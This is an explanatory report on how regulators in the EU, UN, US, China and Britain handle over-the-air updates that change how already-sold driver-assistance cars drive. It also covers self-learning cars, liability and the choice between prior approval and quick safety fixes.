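Researchers have also tried to prepare drivers for a new version before they use it. *Building Mental Models through Preview of Autopilot Behaviors* (2021) argues that drivers should know in advance when a new autopilot will ask them to take over, when it will make a manoeuvre such as a lane change, and where it might fail. In *AutoPreview*, Shen, Wijayaratne and colleagues (2021) propose a tool that uses a stand-in model to tell drivers what the new autopilot would do if it were in control. The researchers wanted to know whether people understood the autopilot's driving style and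 could predict exactly when it would act.

A preview helps most if it covers the driver's own roads. A maker that has run the new model silently can find places where the old and new versions planned to drive differently. If one of those places is on the owner's commute, the car could point it out before the first drive with the new software. The warning would miss any change that the silent run did not reveal, so drivers would still need to stay alert even in places where nothing had ever gone wrong.

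## Who must approve a change in how a sold car drives?

Suppose a carmaker retrains its shared driving model on customers' takeovers at junctions. The new version turns across oncoming traffic in smaller gaps and creeps forward sooner where parked cars block the view. The maker wants to send it to 500,000 Level 2 cars that people already own. The steps it must take first depend on where the cars are.

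| Where the cars are | Before the release | If the new version drives badly |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The maker checks whether the cars' approvals still cover them, and applies for an extension if they don't | The authority can inspect the maker's records and withdraw its update certificate |
| United States | The maker needs no federal approval | NHTSA can investigate, and the maker must recall cars with a safety defect |
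| China | The maker files the update with the authorities, and needs their approval to try out driver assistance on customers | The authorities can order a recall |

### The update certificate

In Europe and many countries elsewhere, a public authority approves each type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. Many of these countries share rules from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), and UN Regulation 156 covers software updates after the sale. *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (UNECE, 2021), the Spanish text in the EU's Official Journal, requires a maker to have a software update management system, a documented set of procedures for preparing, checking and sending updates. An authority assesses the procedures and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. The authority can check on the maker at any time and withdraw the certificate.

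Britain's approval authority, the VCA, calls this an audit-based regulation. According to VCA's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, its staff assess the maker's system and interview the people involved. The authority also tests a sample vehicle to confirm that the maker does what its documents describe. It does not examine every update, so the maker has to assess the junction model itself:

1. The maker identifies the cars that should receive the model and confirms that it suits their last known hardware and software.
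2. It looks for other systems that depend on the one it is updating.
3. It assesses whether the update affects an approved system, alters a function, or changes the car so much that the earlier test results no longer cover it.
4. If the approval no longer covers the car, the maker applies for an extension or a new approval.
5. It records the purpose of the update, the functions it may affect, whether it sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed the maker's checks.
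6. It makes sure that owners can find out, before installation, what the update is for and which functions it changes.

A maker should check which other systems depend on the one it is changing. In Waymo's school-bus fault, a change to the cars' predictions disrupted a separate feature. With a list of connected systems, the engineers would have known to test that feature, but they would still have had to think of testing it with a school bus.

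The third step is the hardest for a retrained model. The junction update adds no feature, because the car could already turn across traffic, so a maker could reasonably argue that no function has changed. An official could just as reasonably reply that the car now accepts gaps it used to refuse. It is easier to settle whether the old test results still apply. If the approval tests included an oncoming car five seconds away, engineers can run that test again. But passing the old tests shows only that the car still behaves acceptably in those scenes, few of which may involve junctions.

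The maker also benefits from deciding that the approval still holds, because it then avoids an application and a delay. The authority can read the maker's reasoning in the records, but it might not do so until after the release.

### A number for the approved software

Regulation 156 also provides for a software identification number, the RXSWIN, where X stands for the number of another regulation. Steering software approved under Regulation 79, for example, has an R79SWIN. The maker keeps a register of the software versions covered by each number, with a hash for each. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port. If the maker does not store these numbers in the car, it must declare the software versions to the authority, and the inspector reads the versions instead.

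The number has to change only when new software leads to an extended or new approval. If the maker decides that the junction model needs neither, the number can stay the same even though the car drives differently. An inspector can use the number to find out which approval applies, but not to tell whether two cars will behave alike at the same junction.

Type approval law covers new vehicles, while national registration law governs cars already on the road. Zastrow (2021), who works for the carmaker Stellantis, argued that countries needed to harmonise their laws to allow updates that affect type approval on registered cars. A later revision of Regulation 156 deals with these cars more directly. According to *UN R156*, a summary page on GlobalAutoRegs, a catalogue of UN vehicle documents, the maker must assign an identification number for every regulation that it assesses during the update,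 unless it plans no software updates for the system concerned.

A further proposal would add update provisions to 13 regulations, including the one on driver assistance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026), makers could then apply for new approvals that distinguish the software in registered cars from the software in new ones. A maker whose latest cars have different hardware could therefore keep updating its older cars under their own approval.

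### When the driving policy is one network

A Level 2 car must also meet UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. The car must monitor whether the driver is paying attention and warn the driver if not. These requirements protect people at a junction only if the driver has time to react to what the car does there.

The Dutch approval authority, RDW, thinks some newer systems cannot meet all of Regulation 171. In *ADAS L2 developments*, RDW staff members Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) write that an end-to-end model may fall short because engineers sometimes cannot practically hold it to specific limits, and because traditional tests may not give repeatable results.

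Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation offers such systems another route, by allowing exemptions for new technology that is incompatible with existing rules. The maker must explain why the technology cannot meet those rules and present test results proving that the car is at least as safe as they require. RDW checks the evidence with simulations, on a test track and on public roads. The approval initially covers only one member state. The maker must then monitor the cars in use and report on them, and the authority considers how each software update affects the exemptions.

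For the junction model, this last requirement is stricter than the general assessment under Regulation 156. If RDW granted an exemption because the old model drove safely on public roads, somebody has to show that this evidence also applies to the new one. Zhao and colleagues' calculations suggest that this could take a great many miles of driving with the new version.

### The 2026 rules for driverless cars

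The UN's new regulation on automated driving systems covers cars that drive themselves, so it wouldn't apply to the Level 2 cars in the example. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls it the first global regulation for fully autonomous driving systems. UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

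The countries concerned can still block draft Regulation 185 after the vote. The United Nations (2026) notified them of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, by 30 January 2027. If adopted, the regulation will enter into force on the date of its adoption.

The regulation relies less on tests with a fixed pass mark than earlier ones did, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The maker must have a safety management system, monitor its cars in use, and present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough. A safety case suits a learned policy better than a short list of tests does, because the maker must explain why its evidence covers roads where it never tested the car. It also leaves more to the authority's judgement.

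Regulators have not yet decided how large a software change can be before the authority must review it again. A plan for later work on the regulation includes "system updates and thresholds" (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). In October 2026, Japan proposed discussing end-to-end systems separately, because outsiders can see little of how these systems reach a decision and investigators may struggle to reproduce a fault or find its cause.

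### Release first, recall later

American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, so no federal official has to approve the junction model before the maker releases it. If the model proves dangerous, NHTSA can demand records, investigate and seek a recall. In a recall, the maker must report the defect and the affected cars to NHTSA, tell the owners, and provide a free remedy. That remedy can be another over-the-air update, which doesn't require owners to bring their cars in.

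The same software update can therefore be a routine release or a recall, depending on why the maker sends it. A second junction model sent to make turns smoother is a routine release, but if the maker sends the same file because the first model pulled out in front of motorcyclists, the file is the remedy for a safety defect and the maker must report a recall. When Tesla corrected FSD Beta 10.3, most of the affected cars had the new software before Tesla filed its recall report.

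Nobody has to approve a recall remedy in advance, and the remedy may not work. Waymo's cars, for example, kept passing stopped school buses after their recall update. Public reporting also depends on someone recognising the fault as a safety defect. If a maker considers the way its cars handle junctions impatient but not unsafe, it can replace the junction model without filing anything.

States can restrict driverless cars, as California did when it barred Waymo from its freeways. The federal regulator, NHTSA, is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists improvements made after deployment among the possible topics, and the comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

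### China and Britain

China controls updates more tightly before release than the United States does. Makers must file over-the-air updates with the authorities before sending them. In 2025, officials told makers not to test and improve driver assistance through remote updates to customers' cars without approval. The officials wanted testing finished before release. A mandatory national standard for vehicle software updates, GB 44496-2024, took effect in January 2026. The same month, China's representative told the UN working party on automated vehicles that China's regulation on automated driving would build on the UN draft and add more detailed requirements.

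Britain has added Regulation 156 to its domestic approval scheme. VCA's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025) says the regulation first becomes mandatory on 1 June 2026, for new types of complete and base vehicles. A maker that already holds a Regulation 156 approval for another market can add it to its British approval.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for separate authorisation of cars that can drive themselves without anyone monitoring them. A Level 2 car does not become self-driving under the Act, however well it handles junctions after an update. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

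### May a car go on learning by itself?

In all the cases so far, the maker retrains the model, freezes it and sends out a copy. A car that retrained its own network after every drive would be much harder to approve. If 500,000 cars each did this twice a day, they would produce a million new versions daily, and no two cars would be quite the same.

In September 2022, members of the UN working party discussed this kind of learning. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the representative of the carmakers' association OICA supported the working party's view that a new version of AI software needs approval under Regulation 156 before deployment if it is relevant to type approval. An expert from the International Telecommunication Union said such software would have to be frozen and tested first. Applied consistently, these views would rule out a driving network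 that changes by itself between approvals. However, they are statements in a meeting report, and the text of Regulation 156 does not mention learning.

Their effect on a car that stores a few facts about a road is less clear. The Porsche prototype saves a new speed for a bend without changing its program. Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, an unofficial English copy of the 2021 text, defines software as "digital data and instruction", which would include the saved speed. But it defines an update as a package used to upgrade software to a new version. A driver pressing a pedal delivers no package and creates no new version in the ordinary sense, so on a literal reading the regulation covers the saved speed but not the way it was changed.

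The sensible solution is to approve the learning function and its limits before the car goes on sale. If the car may learn any speed between 30 and 50 km/h for a bend, testers can check it at both ends of the range, in wet and dry conditions. The maker can then show that no series of pedal presses takes the car outside the tested range. The speed-camera memory in Tesla's version 15 is simple to test because it has only two states for each location, slowing down or not, but an authority would still have to decide whether to accept a function that learns to ignore speed cameras.

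A network that retrains itself has no such range to test, and limits on its output would catch only errors that someone had defined in advance.

A shared map is somewhere in between, because one driver's correction can change how thousands of cars behave at a junction even though their driving network stays the same. A map edit that makes every car run a red light is as dangerous as a bad model, so the maker should at least assess map edits as it would an update to the network.

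Voluntary standards can help makers organise this work. VCA names ISO 24089, on software update engineering, as the standard closest to Regulation 156, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Legislators and approval authorities, not these standards, decide whether a car may change its own driving.

### When a driver taught the car

Suppose a woman presses the accelerator in the same bend every dry morning until her car learns to take it at 60 km/h. Her brother then borrows the car in the rain, and it enters the bend at 60 km/h, slides across the line and hits another vehicle.

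The brother was supervising a Level 2 system and should have slowed down. But he could not have known that the car had learned a higher speed, and the display may not have shown it. Several people who tried Porsche's prototype complained about this.

The sister taught the car that speed, though she may not have known she was teaching it. Even if she knew, she had shown it only how fast she wanted to go on dry mornings. The maker decided to store the speed without recording the weather and to use it for every driver.

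This makes a strong case for holding the maker responsible, because it designed the learning and could have limited it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive supports this view. It treats software as a product, and for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale.

The case against the sister would be stronger if the maker had warned her clearly, asked her to confirm the new speed, and let her delete it, because a driver who confirms a dangerous speed after such a warning has made a choice. Even then, a court might ask why the maker offered that choice at all.

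A court can weigh these arguments only if it knows what the car had learned. The Porsche prototype keeps only the latest speed profile, but a car on sale would need to keep earlier ones too, along with the date of each correction and the conditions at the time. Without those records, nobody could tell whether the car's behaviour came from the sister's corrections or from a software fault.

If her correction had instead gone into a fleet's training data, it would have been one of many thousands the maker chose to train on. It would hardly be fair to hold her responsible for what the model did in somebody else's car.

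### Prior approval or a quick fix

An independent check before release protects cyclists, other drivers and anyone else who never agreed to take part in a test. It also counters the maker's incentive to judge its own update safe. The argument against it is that people can also be injured while an update is delayed, and the strength of that argument depends on what the update is for.

In an invented example, a known fault in the 500,000 cars causes one injury crash every two days, and the maker has a correction that would take 30 days to review. During the review, the fault would cause 15 injury crashes. If the maker released the correction without a review, there would be a 10% chance that it contained a new fault, which would cause five injury crashes a day for four days before the maker withdrew it. The expected number of injury crashes from the new fault is therefore two. Quick release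 would be much better, even if the review were certain to find the new fault.

Now suppose the update only makes the car turn more smoothly at junctions, and the risk of a new fault is the same. Waiting 30 days would delay a more comfortable ride but injure nobody, whereas releasing the update at once would cause an expected two crashes.

It would therefore make sense to let makers send and report narrow safety fixes immediately, while new driving behaviour waits for a review. Switching off an option or restoring an approved version is usually narrow enough, though Tesla left cars without automatic emergency braking for a while when it did this. Retraining a model is not a narrow fix, even when it is meant to remove one danger, because the new model may handle other situations worse, as happened with cut-ins in tests by Ren and colleagues. Makers would also be tempted to label every release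 a safety fix, so the quick route should exclude updates that combine a correction with new behaviour.

Medical regulators have developed another option for software that changes often. IMDRF (2026), an international forum of medical device regulators, describes plans in which a maker specifies future changes and the regulator authorises them in advance. A carmaker could submit its retraining procedure, the limits on what may change, and the tests that every new model must pass. Once the regulator authorised this plan, the carmaker could release the junction model without a new application, provided the release stayed within the plan.

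In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a similar approach for cars to the UN's group on artificial intelligence. Authorities would audit how a maker collects data, trains and tests its models, controls changes and monitors the results. They would then not need to approve each model update.

Auditors need to know what good practice looks like. An earlier proposal to set up a UN group on AI warned that approval authorities have no frame of reference for auditing its development, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*. The group's reference document is due in June 2027, according to a progress report on GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA* (2026) records that Canada's representative urged experts to work with industry and not to assume that the field is mature enough to regulate. Until auditors have such a reference, an authority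 that waived the approval of individual models would rely heavily on the maker's own tests.
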